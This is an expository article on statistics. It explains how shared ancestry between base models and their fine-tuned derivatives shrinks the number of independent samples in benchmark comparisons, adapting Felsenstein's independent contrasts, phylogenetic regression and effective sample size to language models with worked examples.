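# How Many Independent Samples Do Related AI Models Provide? Correcting Benchmark Comparisons for Shared Ancestry

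## Why related models are not separate observations

Researchers often draw general conclusions about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, from the scores of dozens of models. How far such a conclusion can be trusted depends on how many independent observations the scores contain. There are fewer independent observations than models when many of the models descend from one ancestor, because a model inherits much of what it can do from the model its developers started with. Comparative biologists had the same problem with species. When they related brain weight to body weight, for example, they had long counted each species as one data point, although species with a recent common ancestor resemble each other by inheritance. Felsenstein (1985) explained the error in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* and gave a general method of correcting for it.

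### Scores, base models and derivatives

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a model's score is usually the share of items it answers correctly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool, since readers care about the skill and seldom about those particular items. The score then has a standard error, which is the typical distance between the score on one such draw and the score on the whole pool. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a model that gets a share p of n items right. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates that a model that solves half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With 1,500 items, it would be 1.3 points.

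A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. In pretraining, a developer starts from random weights and adjusts them over an enormous body of text until the model predicts well how a text continues. The result is a base model. Because pretraining is expensive, developers reuse base models by training them further on narrower material, such as sample conversations or programming tasks. This is called fine-tuning, and the resulting model is a derivative. Merging models or compressing one also produces derivatives. All the models that descend from one base model, directly or through other derivatives, form a lineage.

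Derivatives are very common. Hugging Face (2026), a popular site for publishing open models, reported that it had more than 2 million public models in 2025. In August 2026 it counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the models of the Chinese company Alibaba, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day, as quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba's own figure, in Fortune (2026), is over 300,000. The count may depend heavily on what qualifies as a derivative. According to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, over 113,000 models used Qwen as a base by mid-2025, but over 200,000 repositories carried the Qwen tag.

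The Qwen derivatives belong to more than one lineage. Qwen is a model family, a set of models that one developer releases under one series name, and Alibaba says the family has more than 460 open models. A series can include models with different numbers of weights, and the developer may have pretrained each size from scratch. If so, the sizes share a name, a team and probably a lot of training text, but no ancestor.

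Conversely, models with different names and makers can share ancestry. Composer 2 is a programming model from the software company Cursor, and Kimi K2.5 comes from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, as the starting point. Cursor then trained it further on mostly code and applied reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to success on practice tasks. Cursor calls the earlier stage "continued pretraining", but it began from Moonshot's weights, so Composer 2 is a derivative. Moonshot confirmed the link in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes the later Composer 2.5 as starting from the same weights. A results table that lists Kimi K2.5, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 therefore has three rows from a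 single lineage.

### One model under a hundred names

Suppose someone uploads one model under 100 names, and a researcher who does not know this tests all 100 to estimate how well language models in general do on a benchmark. Ignoring chance variation in the answers, every copy gets the same score, say 62 percent. The usual standard error of an average is the spread among the observations divided by the square root of their number. The spread here is zero, so the standard error is zero, and the researcher reports that models average 62 percent with no uncertainty, despite having observed only one model.

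Suppose a hundred users each fine-tune their copy on their own data, and the scores scatter around 62 with a standard deviation of 3 points. The usual formula gives a standard error of 3/√100, or 0.3 points. But if base models differ from one another with a standard deviation of 10 points, all 100 derivatives share their base model's advantage or handicap, and averaging their scores does not remove it. The true standard error of their mean, as an estimate of the average over models in general, is √(10² + 3²/100), or about 10 points, which is more than thirty times what the usual formula gives. Adding another thousand derivatives of the same base would leave it at about 10 points, while using one derivative from each of 100 separate base models would reduce it to about 1.

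A correlation measures how closely related models' scores resemble each other. It is 0 when one model's score doesn't help predict another's and 1 when the two rise and fall exactly together. In the example, the correlation between any two derivatives of the same base is the shared variance divided by the total variance, 100/(100 + 9), or 0.92. For exact copies it is 1. The correlation falls as fine-tuning makes the derivatives more different, and each derivative adds a little more information, so there is no sharp line between a copy and a separate observation.

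Ecologists call the researcher's mistake pseudoreplication, a term from Hurlbert (1984), *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. Hurlbert imagined an ecologist comparing how fast maple leaves decay at two depths in a lake. The ecologist puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot 1 metre down and another eight at a single spot 10 metres down. A statistically significant difference between the two sets of bags is evidence that the two spots differ, but not that the two depths do, since two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert found this mistake in 27 percent of 176 published experimental studies, and in 48 percent of those that used statistical tests.

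Hurlbert defines pseudoreplication as testing with "an error term inappropriate to the hypothesis being considered", so whether data are pseudoreplicated depends on the claim being tested. A hundred derivatives of one base model are excellent data on what fine-tuning does to that base model, but they become pseudoreplicates when someone uses them to draw conclusions about models in general.

### Sampling items and sampling models

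A study that runs several models on a benchmark uses a sample of all possible items and a sample of all the models it is meant to describe. Adding items makes each model's score more precise but does not increase the number of models. With a million items, the researcher in the example would know the uploaded model's score to within a twentieth of a point but would still have measured only one model.

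Pseudoreplication can occur among prompts as well as among models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models, analysed 8,830 responses as if they were independent, although the same 350 prompts recurred across eight model variants. By the paper's own estimate, the responses are equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones (the effective sample size), and the published confidence intervals are roughly 2.3 times too narrow. That adjustment accounts only for the repeated prompts. Eight Gemini variants are enough for an audit of Gemini, but no adjustment for prompts can make them a sample of language models in general.

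An analysis can account for the sampling of both items and models. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) compared 72 independently trained runs, three for each of 24 experimental conditions. In its statistical model, the log-odds of a correct answer are μ + a + b, where μ depends on the condition, a on the item and b on the run. The a term accounts for some items being hard for every model, and the b term accounts for chance differences between runs that affect all of a run's answers. The statistical model draws each b independently, which suits independent runs. For derivatives of a few shared base models, the b terms would be correlated, and an independent term for each model would miss that correlation.

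Most existing advice on language-model experiments does not account for shared ancestry. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that researchers independently sample or manipulate. When a study compares several models, that unit is the model, so the average of twenty runs of one model counts as one observation. Lin also lists ways in which responses can depend on each other: repeated queries to one model, one model under several conditions, and several items about one passage. The list does not include shared ancestry. Two models that share a base model are not independent draws, and Lin's rule does not account for the dependence between them.

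### Three questions that need different counts

Whether shared ancestry matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. The question may be which of two named models scores higher, what the average of a trait is across models in general, or how two traits are correlated across models.

A company choosing between two models wants to know about those two models, not a larger population of models. Statisticians would treat model as a fixed effect and the items as random, as Mandujano Reyes (2026) does in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*. The comparison then needs no correction for ancestry, because its uncertainty comes from the choice of items and from chance in the models' answers.

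Shared ancestry makes the estimated difference between two models' scores more precise. When models A and B answer the same n items, Miller's formula for paired comparison gives the variance of that difference as (Var A + Var B − 2 Cov(A, B))/n. Similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same items, which makes the covariance large. If both models have the same variance and their item scores correlate at r, the variance of the difference is 1 − r times what separate sets of items would give, which is half at r = 0.5 and a tenth at r = 0.9. Wang shows this effect by comparing, on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, two training runs that began from the same saved weights. An analysis that ignored the shared items found no meaningful difference. Pairing the items put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each run's answers over five successive saved versions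 raised it to 3.5.

Mandujano Reyes compared six open models on 1,497 items from MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects. The widest gap was between Mistral-7B-v0.1, which scored 29.1 percent, and its chat-tuned derivative, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which scored 23.8 percent. That gap is about four times the paired standard error of 1.3 points, and the models' common descent gives no reason to doubt it. But it does not establish that chat tuning lowers MMLU-Pro scores in general. In the same table, Yi-6B scored 25.3 percent and its chat version scored higher, at 27.1 percent, though the difference was less than two standard errors.

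That broader conclusion is about an average over models in general, so ancestry counts in full. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) repeats an old warning from language research that an experimenter who tests some nouns and verbs, and analyses them as if they were all the nouns and verbs there are, cannot justify generalising to the rest. The same holds for models. *GYROval* (2026) goes further, arguing that even a ranking of models requires treating each model as a cluster of answers, and that panels of 11 to 20 models then give false positives in 8 to 12 percent of tests instead of the nominal 5 percent. This seems too strict for a ranking of named models, but it fits claims about models in general, where the problem is worse still if the 20 models come from six lineages. When there are very few models, Lin recommends that researchers only describe the ones they tested.

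Testing whether two traits are related, such as whether models that are better at mathematics are also better at programming, requires a separate count of independent samples. Felsenstein imagined two species that separated long ago and now differ in both brain and body weight. Two points always lie on a straight line, so they are no evidence that the traits are related. Each species then gives rise to 100 nearly identical daughter species. A biologist who draws 50 of the 200 at random and treats them as independent will probably find a significant correlation, but *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (2025), from the research company Arcadia Science, puts the real sample size at two. Two base models with 100 derivatives each would produce the same misleading correlation if one base model happened to be stronger in both subjects.

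Derivatives that have drifted can still help show whether two traits change together. If those that gained most in mathematics after leaving their base model also gained most in programming, that is new evidence of a link, because the gains arose separately in each derivative. A set of models can therefore provide many observations of how two traits change together but very few of either trait's average. Felsenstein's independent contrasts use these separate changes by taking scaled differences between relatives.

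### The tree

To know which differences arose separately, a researcher needs a record of which species or models descend from which. Biologists draw this record as a tree. The root is the common ancestor, the nodes are the points where one line splits into several, and the tips are the observed species or models. The length of each branch is the amount of change expected along it, measured as a variance. Felsenstein assumed that this length was proportional to time for species. For models, the amount of further training is an obvious substitute for time, but scores may not change in proportion to it.

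In a tree of language models, separately pretrained base models branch from the root, and derivatives branch from their base models. Most ancestral species are extinct, but a base model is often still available for testing, in which case it appears as its own tip on a branch of length zero. The root represents the average around which base models scatter and usually does not correspond to an actual model. Connecting all base models directly to the root assumes that they are independent of one another, but they may not be if their training text overlaps.

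In a star tree, every tip branches straight from the root. According to teaching slides from the University of British Columbia, an analyst who ignores descent is in effect assuming a star tree. Felsenstein illustrated the problem with a regression of brain size on body size across eight species. On a star tree, the regression has six degrees of freedom, because it estimates a slope and an intercept from eight observations. If the eight species are really four pairs of close relatives, there are very nearly four independent points and the degrees of freedom are closer to two, so a test based on six will give significant results too often. Eight chat models built in pairs on four base models have a tree of the same shape. How close their eight scores come to providing only four independent observations depends on the branch lengths. The shorter the separate fine-tuning is relative to the differences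 between the base models, the less the second model in each pair adds.

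## Felsenstein's independent contrasts, worked on a small set of models

In Felsenstein's method, the researcher correlates differences between relatives' scores instead of the scores themselves, and chooses the differences so that no two depend on the same stretch of history.

### Two groups and a false correlation

Felsenstein's worst case has 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives. In the paper's example, two traits change independently of each other along every branch. A regression across all 40 species still gives a significant slope (p < 0.05), although neither group alone has one. The slope comes from the gap between the two group averages, as it did with the two species and their 200 daughters. Felsenstein puts the number of independent points nearer to 3 than to 40. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, does not fix the problem, because it also comes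 close to significance (p < 0.065).

Felsenstein allowed an exception for traits that respond almost at once to present conditions. Nothing of the ancestor's value survives in such traits, so relatives are no more alike than unrelated ones and the problem disappears. A few properties of language models may come close to this, such as whether a model answers in a format it was fine-tuned to use, but factual knowledge probably does not. Felsenstein advised anyone who leaves out the tree to state this assumption openly.

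### Random change along a branch

The correction needs an assumption about how traits change, and Felsenstein used Brownian motion. Under Brownian motion, a trait takes many small steps, each equally likely to go up or down and independent of earlier steps. Over a branch of length v, the total change follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s²v, where s² is the trait's rate of change. Two traits can have different rates, and their steps can be correlated. The researcher wants to estimate that correlation.

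Suppose two sister models, A and B, are on branches of length v_A and v_B. Changes before the split affected both models equally, so they cancel in the difference X_A − X_B. This difference has mean zero and variance s²(v_A + v_B). Dividing it by √(v_A + v_B) makes the variance s² regardless of branch length, so differences from different pairs are on the same scale. Another pair of sisters elsewhere in the tree changed along other branches, so its difference is independent of the first.

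Felsenstein saw many reasons to doubt that real traits behave this way. Selection can push a trait in one direction along several successive branches, and a shared environment can push it the same way in separate lineages. Language models face similar pressures, since developers train for improvement and often use the same popular datasets.

### The algorithm on four models

The algorithm works from the tips of the tree towards the root:

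1. Pick two tips, i and j, that share an immediate ancestor k. For each trait, subtract one tip's value from the other's.
2. Divide each difference by √(v_i + v_j). The result is a standardized independent contrast.
3. Remove the two tips and estimate the value at k as (X_i/v_i + X_j/v_j)/(1/v_i + 1/v_j). This average gives more weight to the tip on the shorter branch, which has had less opportunity to drift from the ancestor.
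4. Lengthen the branch below k by v_i v_j/(v_i + v_j). The value at k is only an estimate, and its error has the same effect as a little extra random change.
5. Treat k as a tip and repeat until one tip is left. Then regress the Y contrasts on the X contrasts, with the line forced through the origin.

A tree with n tips yields n − 1 contrasts. When more than two branches leave the same node, for example because one base model has many derivatives, the analyst treats the node as a series of two-way splits joined by branches of length zero.

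This example uses invented numbers. Two base models are each 4 units from the root, and each has two fine-tunes 1 unit further out: A and B from Base 1, and C and D from Base 2. X is a mathematics score and Y is a programming score.

| Model | Base | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 60 | 80 |
| B | 1 | 62 | 78 |
| C | 2 | 70 | 90 |
| D | 2 | 72 | 88 |

Across the four models, the ordinary correlation between X and Y is 0.92. It looks as if models that are good at mathematics are also good at programming.

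The first two contrasts compare siblings. A minus B is −2 in X and +2 in Y, and dividing by √2 gives −1.41 and 1.41. C minus D gives the same values. Step 3 places each base halfway between its fine-tunes, so Base 1 is at 61 in X and 79 in Y, and Base 2 is at 71 and 89. Step 4 lengthens each base's branch from 4 to 4.5, for a total of 9. Base 1 minus Base 2 is −10 on both tests, and dividing by √9 gives a third contrast of −10/3 on each.

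| Comparison | Difference (X, Y) | Summed branch length | Standardized contrast (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | −2, 2 | 2 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| C − D | −2, 2 | 2 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| Base 1 − Base 2 | −10, −10 | 9 | −3.33, −3.33 |

The line goes through the origin because the direction of subtraction is arbitrary. Using B minus A instead of A minus B reverses the sign of the contrast in both traits, which leaves a correlation about zero unchanged. That correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. The products sum to −2 − 2 + 11.11 = 7.11, and the squares sum to 15.11 for each trait, so the correlation is 0.47.

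With so few models, neither correlation is significant at the 5 percent level, but the correction raises the p-value from 0.08 to 0.53. Both tests have two degrees of freedom. The correction shrinks the base difference to its proper size relative to the differences between siblings, from five times as large in the raw scores to less than two and a half times as large after scaling.

Within each lineage the relation is negative. B is 2 points better than A at mathematics and 2 points worse at programming, and D differs from C in the same way. The positive relation comes entirely from the one difference between the bases. The figure of 0.47 therefore averages a slope of +1 between bases with a slope of −1 between siblings, and describes neither. Felsenstein warned that a relationship may differ between close and distant relatives, and suggested testing whether the slope depends on the variance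 of the contrast. Anyone who uses the method on models should at least plot the contrasts and mark which come from fine-tuning and which from pretraining.

The result also depends heavily on the branch lengths. If the fine-tuning branches were a third of a unit long instead of one unit, the correlation would be zero, and at a quarter of a unit it would be −0.14. A 2-point difference between siblings is more surprising on shorter branches, so it counts more. Since the amount of further training is only a rough guide to branch length, a careful analyst would try several lengths.

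Benchmark noise makes short branches risky. On a test with 1,500 items, scores in this range have standard errors of 1 point or slightly more. If the two siblings answered separate sets of items, a difference of 2 points between them would be about what chance produces. Using the same items for both reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it. Each model's noise is independent of the others', so the analyst should add its variance to that model's outermost branch. Otherwise the algorithm divides a noisy difference by a small number, which makes the difference look like strong evidence.

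If the base model is one of the tips, step 3 returns the base's own score and step 4 adds nothing. However, including the base creates a new problem, because fine-tuning tends to raise scores and Brownian motion assumes an average change of zero. Suppose Base 1 had scored 55 and 75 and Base 2 had scored 65 and 85, so that all four fine-tunes improved on both tests. Adding the bases to the illustration gives five contrasts, again with a correlation of 0.92. The general improvement looks like four separate cases of the two skills rising together. Subtracting the average gain from every fine-tune first (6 points in X and 4 in Y) lowers the correlation to 0.52. Comparisons between siblings avoid the problem when both had similar training, because the common gain cancels.

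A student at one of Felsenstein's seminars suggested a fallback for when most of the tree is unknown. The method uses pairs whose members certainly share an ancestor that no other pair shares, such as two seals, two whales and two bats, and counts how often the two traits differ in the same direction within a pair. With models, this requires knowing only that the two derivatives in each pair share a base. If six pairs all agree, a sign test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.03. The test ignores the size of the differences, and the pairing discards at least half of the data.

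### The same calculation as a regression

Most biologists now use phylogenetic regression, which works on the original scores and gives the same slope. Ordinary regression writes the scores as y = Zβ + ε, where Z holds a column of ones and a column of X values, β holds the intercept and slope, and ε holds the errors. It assumes that the errors are independent. Phylogenetic regression gives them the covariance σ²C instead, where each entry of C is the length of the path from the root that two models share. The estimate is

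β̂ = (ZᵀC⁻¹Z)⁻¹ZᵀC⁻¹y.

In the illustration, the matrix C has 5 on the diagonal, 4 for models A and B and for models C and D, and 0 for every pair from different bases. The formula gives the same slope as the contrasts, 0.47. On a star tree with equal branches, the matrix is a multiple of the identity, so it cancels and the formula reduces to ordinary regression, which gives a slope of 0.92.

The book chapter *Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* compares phylogenetic models with multilevel models to show how similar they are. On a tree with only two levels, the two are equivalent. Giving each base model its own random effect, with four times the variance of the separate fine-tuning effects, produces the same C.

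Pagel's lambda, which the biologist Mark Pagel introduced in 1999, is a multiplier between 0 and 1 for the off-diagonal entries of C. The analysis uses the full tree at λ = 1 and a star tree at λ = 0. Intermediate values have the effect of shortening the shared branches and lengthening the outermost ones. In the illustration, the slope falls from 0.92 at λ = 0 to 0.83 at 0.5, 0.61 at 0.9 and 0.47 at 1. Researchers usually estimate λ from the data, and the estimate measures the phylogenetic signal in the errors, meaning how much more the errors of relatives resemble each other than those of tips drawn at random.

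As Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018) point out in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, ordinary regression assumes that the errors around the line are independent, but not that the data are. Suppose the predictor is a model's number of parameters, which ordinary fine-tuning leaves unchanged. Siblings then have identical predictors and similar scores. If score depended only on size, plus noise peculiar to each model, ordinary regression would still be correct. It goes wrong when siblings fall on the same side of the line, as they would if one base model had better training text than another of the same size. Finding signal in size and in score separately therefore doesn't show that the regression needs correcting, because the signal that matters is in the errors.

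Checking whether siblings share errors takes more than a few lineages. In the illustration, the errors around the ordinary line are +1.5 for A, −2.3 for B, +2.3 for C and −1.5 for D. Siblings fall on opposite sides of the line, so there is no sign of shared error, although both traits plainly run in lineages. Shared error could hardly show up with only two lineages, because a straight line can always pass close to both averages. A line could not always pass close to the averages of ten bases, so any tendency of siblings to err in the same direction would become visible.

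The four models are too few to estimate λ reliably. Maximum likelihood puts λ at 0, which gives the slope of 0.92. Restricted maximum likelihood, which accounts for the coefficients also being estimated, puts it at 1, which gives 0.47. The choice of which trait to predict can also matter, because the errors in Y given X need not have the same phylogenetic signal as the errors in X given Y. *Dependent variable selection in phylogenetic generalized least squares regression analysis* describes many conflicting results, in real and simulated data, when researchers swapped the predictor and the response under a fitted λ.

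### Variation credited to history by default

By 2011 the correction was nearly compulsory in biology. In a presidential address to the American Society of Naturalists, Losos described comparative studies without it as "essentially unpublishable". Westoby, Leishman and Lord had already objected in 1995, in *On misinterpreting the "phylogenetic correction"*. According to Uyeda and colleagues, the three worried that putting the tree into an analysis favours some causal explanations over others before anyone has looked at the evidence.

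Westoby, Yates and colleagues (2023) make this argument at length in *Phylogenetically conservative trait correlation*. Tall plants tend to have large seeds, possibly because their seedlings face more competition before they can reproduce, which favours large seeds. If that pressure has acted throughout a lineage's history and still acts today, its species have large seeds both by inheritance and because selection keeps them large. Ecologists call this phylogenetic niche conservatism. An analysis that gives little weight to differences between major lineages then gives little weight to the effect the ecologist is looking for.

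Two simulations in the paper show why the data cannot distinguish a correlation produced by history from one produced by a continuing constraint. In the first, two lineages start far apart and then drift by Brownian motion, with no link between the traits. In the second, species can survive only with certain combinations of the two traits, and new species tend to come from whichever lineage is already nearby. Both simulations produce similar scatter plots.

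The correction can make an analysis miss a real correlation. Westoby and colleagues also simulated 400 datasets of 200 species under each of several scenarios. In one, the traits were correlated only in the part of their variation that follows the tree, and phylogenetic regression with λ = 1 typically found no relationship. Most splits in a tree are near the tips, so a difference between major lineages is one contrast among many. The paper's example is the divergence of flowering plants from conifers and their relatives, which counts as a single contrast but accounts for a great deal of how plants differ today.

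Harvey, Read and Nee (1995), in *Why ecologists need to be phylogenetically challenged*, replied that niche conservatism is just one of the reasons close relatives may be alike. This is a fair answer to anyone who would drop the tree altogether. The possibility that a present cause kept relatives alike is not evidence that it did, and neither is the raw correlation. But the reply does not justify attributing the shared part to history either.

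Uyeda and colleagues side with Westoby, for a more specific reason. In British birds, the correlation between body size and abundance changes sign depending on whether the analyst averages by species, genus or a broader group. Defenders of the correction had taken this as proof that the analysis must use the tree. Uyeda and colleagues invented two causal explanations that could produce the same data. If large bodies make a species more likely to migrate, and migration raises abundance, then migration is part of size's effect on abundance, and ordinary regression correctly estimates the total effect. If migration is instead a common cause of both size and abundance, phylogenetic regression is correct. The data cannot distinguish the two explanations. They quote the 1995 paper: "No statistical procedure can substitute for thinking about alternative evolutionary scenarios and their plausibility".

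The same choice arises with language models. A developer may want to know whether fine-tuning a model to be better at mathematics will also make it better at programming. A strong base model raises both scores whatever fine-tuning does, so the developer needs to remove this common cause. In the illustration, the two sibling contrasts are the relevant evidence, and they suggest a trade-off between the two skills.

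Someone else may want to know whether pretraining choices that improve mathematics also improve programming. The shared base is then the cause of interest, so removing what siblings share would remove the effect. Neither 0.92 nor 0.47 is the right estimate, because each mixes pretraining with fine-tuning. The relevant evidence is the contrast between Base 1 and Base 2, where the programming score rises one point for each point in mathematics. This single contrast cannot establish a general relationship. Westoby's objection changes which estimate is relevant, but it does not add any bases, and extra derivatives only help to estimate each base's scores more precisely.

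With enough bases, an analyst can estimate both relations at once. Westoby and colleagues recommend a model that treats the two traits as joint outcomes and splits each into a part that follows the tree and a part that does not. Write λ_X and λ_Y for the share of each trait's variance that follows the tree, ρ_tree for the correlation between the inherited parts and ρ_own for the correlation between the rest. The total correlation is then

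ρ = ρ_tree √(λ_X λ_Y) + ρ_own √((1 − λ_X)(1 − λ_Y)).

Sums of squares give a rough version of this split for the four models. About 96 percent of the variation in each score lies between lineages, where the correlation is +1, and 4 percent lies within them, where it is −1. The overall correlation is therefore 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92, as before. The split is much more informative than a single slope, although a serious estimate of ρ_tree would need far more than two bases. It also doesn't identify the cause of a high ρ_tree, which could be that mathematics and programming draw on the same abilities, or only that developers who invest in one also invest in the other.

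### A single event at the base of a lineage

Uyeda and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies where correcting for ancestry is appropriate. They simulated two unrelated traits by Brownian motion on a tree like Felsenstein's worst case, with two groups of species. Then they added one sudden jump in both traits on the branch leading to one group. The sizes of the two jumps were also unrelated, so a sound method should have found a significant relationship about 5 percent of the time. As the jumps grew relative to ordinary change, independent contrasts gave significant results far more often. Phylogenetic regression has the same fault because it is the same calculation. Fitting λ does not help, because the analysis fails both with no correction (λ = 0) and with full correction (λ = 1).

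Contrasts confine the jump to one data point but do not limit that point's influence. Least squares minimises squared errors, so a single contrast far from all the others pulls the fitted line towards it. If A and B each scored 30 points lower on both tests, with nothing else changed, the bases would be 40 points apart. The correlation of the contrasts would rise from 0.47 to 0.96, with a p-value of 0.04, even though siblings would still show a perfect negative relation and there would still be only one difference between bases.

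Uyeda and colleagues propose comparing the regression with a rival explanation, in which two unrelated events on the same branch shifted X and Y. Under that explanation, X should not help to predict Y once the analyst knows which side of the events each tip is on. To test this on derivatives, the analyst adds a separate intercept for each base model. In the illustration, the slope then becomes −1, however far apart the bases are.

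They found a partial case of this in real data. In 2009, Scales and colleagues studied muscle fibres in 22 lizard species and concluded that the way a species escapes predators best explained its muscle composition. Much of the support came from horned lizards, a single unusual group with one ancestral shift. When Uyeda and colleagues allowed for unexplained shifts, escape behaviour still explained part of the pattern, but the evidence was weaker.

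Traits that are simply present or absent can be even more misleading. All mammals produce milk and have middle ear bones, and no other animals do, so each trait arose once, on the same branch. Let t be the length of that branch and T the total length of the tree. If each trait was bound to arise exactly once, the chance that both arose on that branch is (t/T)² if they are independent and t/T if one always comes with the other. The standard test statistic is twice the log of the ratio of these chances, 2 ln(T/t). It depends only on the tree, and it grows as the researcher adds species. Suppose one base model introduced both a long context window and a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into units, and all its derivatives kept them. If that branch made up a tenth of the tree's total length, the statistic would be 4.6. Adding derivatives until the branch made up a hundredth would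 double the statistic to 9.2, although neither trait had arisen again.

Adams, Cain and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Phylogenetic Regression*, offer a remedy for continuous traits. They replaced least squares with robust estimators, which limit how much any one point can affect the line. They tested these on simulated trees of 64 to 1,024 species with a single jump. The MM estimator, which starts from a line that resists outliers and then refines it, performed best. Applied to contrasts, it kept false positives under control even for very large jumps and detected real relationships about as often as least squares did.

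Robust estimation did not work in phylogenetic regression, even though phylogenetic regression and independent contrasts are equivalent under least squares. Contrasts turn the jump into one outlier among many ordinary points. Phylogenetic regression keeps one point per species, so the species that inherited the jump form a second cluster. In these simulations that cluster was half of the data, which is too much for any robust estimator to treat as outliers. This is a practical reason to calculate Felsenstein's contrasts explicitly for language models, although most software makes phylogenetic regression easier.

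Adams and colleagues mostly simulated one jump per tree, and they do not claim a complete solution. Collections of language models may often be harder cases. If every pretraining run is a large jump compared with the fine-tuning that follows, a study with 15 bases has 14 large contrasts between them, and no single one stands out. The three contrasts in the illustration are too few to identify an outlier.

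Robust estimation also assumes that the jump is a nuisance. Suppose Base 2's developer added a large amount of code to the pretraining text and wants to know whether this improved mathematics. The jump is then the evidence the developer needs, and a robust estimator would discount it. Testing many derivatives can show that Base 2's lineage is better at mathematics, and by how much, but not that the code was responsible, because the derivatives also inherited every other difference between Base 2 and Base 1. To separate these causes, the developer would have to pretrain more bases, some with the added code and some without it.

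## How many independent samples a tree contains

The choice between testing more derivatives and testing more base models depends on what a study is meant to estimate. The same set of models can have an effective sample size (the equivalent number of independent observations) of about 6 for one quantity and nearly 500 for another.

In a hypothetical example, five unrelated base models have 100 fine-tunes each, for a total of 500 scores. Scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across models in general, and the scores of two fine-tunes of the same base have a correlation of 0.8. The choice of base therefore accounts for 80 of the total variance of 100, and fine-tuning accounts for the other 20. On a tree of height 1, the branches from the root to the bases are 0.8 long, and the fine-tuning branches are 0.2 long.

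### The mean

Suppose there are k lineages with m models each, so that n = km. The variance of the average score is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by n². Each model contributes its own variance, σ², and a covariance of ρσ² with each of its m − 1 siblings, where ρ is the correlation within lineages. So

Var(mean) = [nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²]/n² = (σ²/n)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, usually credited to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Pollsters use it when they interview several people in each household or village. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In the illustration the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.8 = 80.2, so the 500 models count as 500/80.2, or 6.2, independent ones. The standard error of the mean is 4.0 points, while the formula for independent data would give 0.45.

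Lineages are rarely the same size, and derivatives can have derivatives of their own. Ané (2008), in *Analysis of Comparative Data with Hierarchical Autocorrelation*, derived an effective sample size for a tree of any shape. Let R be the matrix of correlations between the tips, Y the column of scores and 1 a column of ones. The most precise unbiased estimate of the mean is a weighted average, 1ᵀR⁻¹Y/(1ᵀR⁻¹1), with variance σ²/(1ᵀR⁻¹1). The average of n_e independent observations has variance σ²/n_e, so the two are equally precise when

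n_e = 1ᵀR⁻¹1,

which is the sum of all the entries of the inverse correlation matrix. With equal-sized lineages every model gets the same weight, and the formula reduces to n divided by the design effect. Ané makes the same link by drawing grouped data as a tree, with one branch from the root to each group and a short branch to each member.

The weights matter a lot when one lineage dominates. Suppose 460 of the 500 models come from one base and 10 from each of the other four. The best weights give every lineage almost equal influence, and the effective sample size is 6.1. The plain average of the 500 scores has an effective sample size of only 1.5, because it mostly measures the dominant lineage.

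Adding fine-tunes to a fixed set of bases cannot push the effective sample size past a ceiling. Ané's proof imagines that the researcher could observe the trait partway along each of the k branches that leave the root, at a distance t from it, where t is the length of the shortest of these branches. Those k values are independent, and each has variance s²t around the root value, where s² is again the trait's rate of change. Their average therefore has variance s²t/k. Everything the tips reveal about the root passes through those k points, so no estimate from the tips can be more precise. A single tip at height T has variance s²T, and dividing this by s²t/k gives

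n_e ≤ kT/t.

In the illustration, the ceiling is 5 × 1/0.8 = 6.25 effective samples. One fine-tune from each base gives 5, three from each give 5.8, and 100 from each give 6.2. The 495 models added after the first five contribute 1.2 effective samples in total, while a single fine-tune of a sixth, unrelated base would add 1.

Real trees of species show the same thing. Ané calculated an effective sample size of 5.54 for the ancestral flower diameter of 25 plant species, which makes the confidence interval more than twice as wide as 25 independent species would give. A tree of 49 mammals gave only 6.11. She then looked for the best subset of each tree by comparing 1,000 random subsets of each size with subsets chosen by a stepwise search. On both trees, about 15 well-chosen species came close to the maximum effective sample size. The search used only the tree, so a researcher can run it before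 collecting any data. It favours species whose lineages split off early. For language models, that means including one model derived from each available base before adding a second from any of them.

The ceiling rises only if new branches leave the tree near the root. Ané calculated how fast precision then improves on a symmetric tree in which every node has d branches. Each round of growth multiplies the number of tips by d and shortens the branches at the root to a fraction q of their former length. If q is above 1/d, each round eventually multiplies the variance of the estimated mean by q. With d = 2 and q = 0.7, doubling the number of tips then cuts the variance by 30 percent, whereas doubling an independent sample would halve it. A developer could add early branches by restarting pretraining from a checkpoint saved near the beginning, but a new run from random weights would add more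 information.

### Slopes, fine-tuning recipes and pretraining data

A slope between two traits has no such ceiling. If both traits follow Brownian motion on the tree, Ané proves that the variance of the estimated slope is proportional to 1/(n − 3) for a single predictor, which is almost what n independent observations would give. This is because each pair of siblings provides separate evidence, as in Felsenstein's method, and the 500 models yield 499 contrasts.

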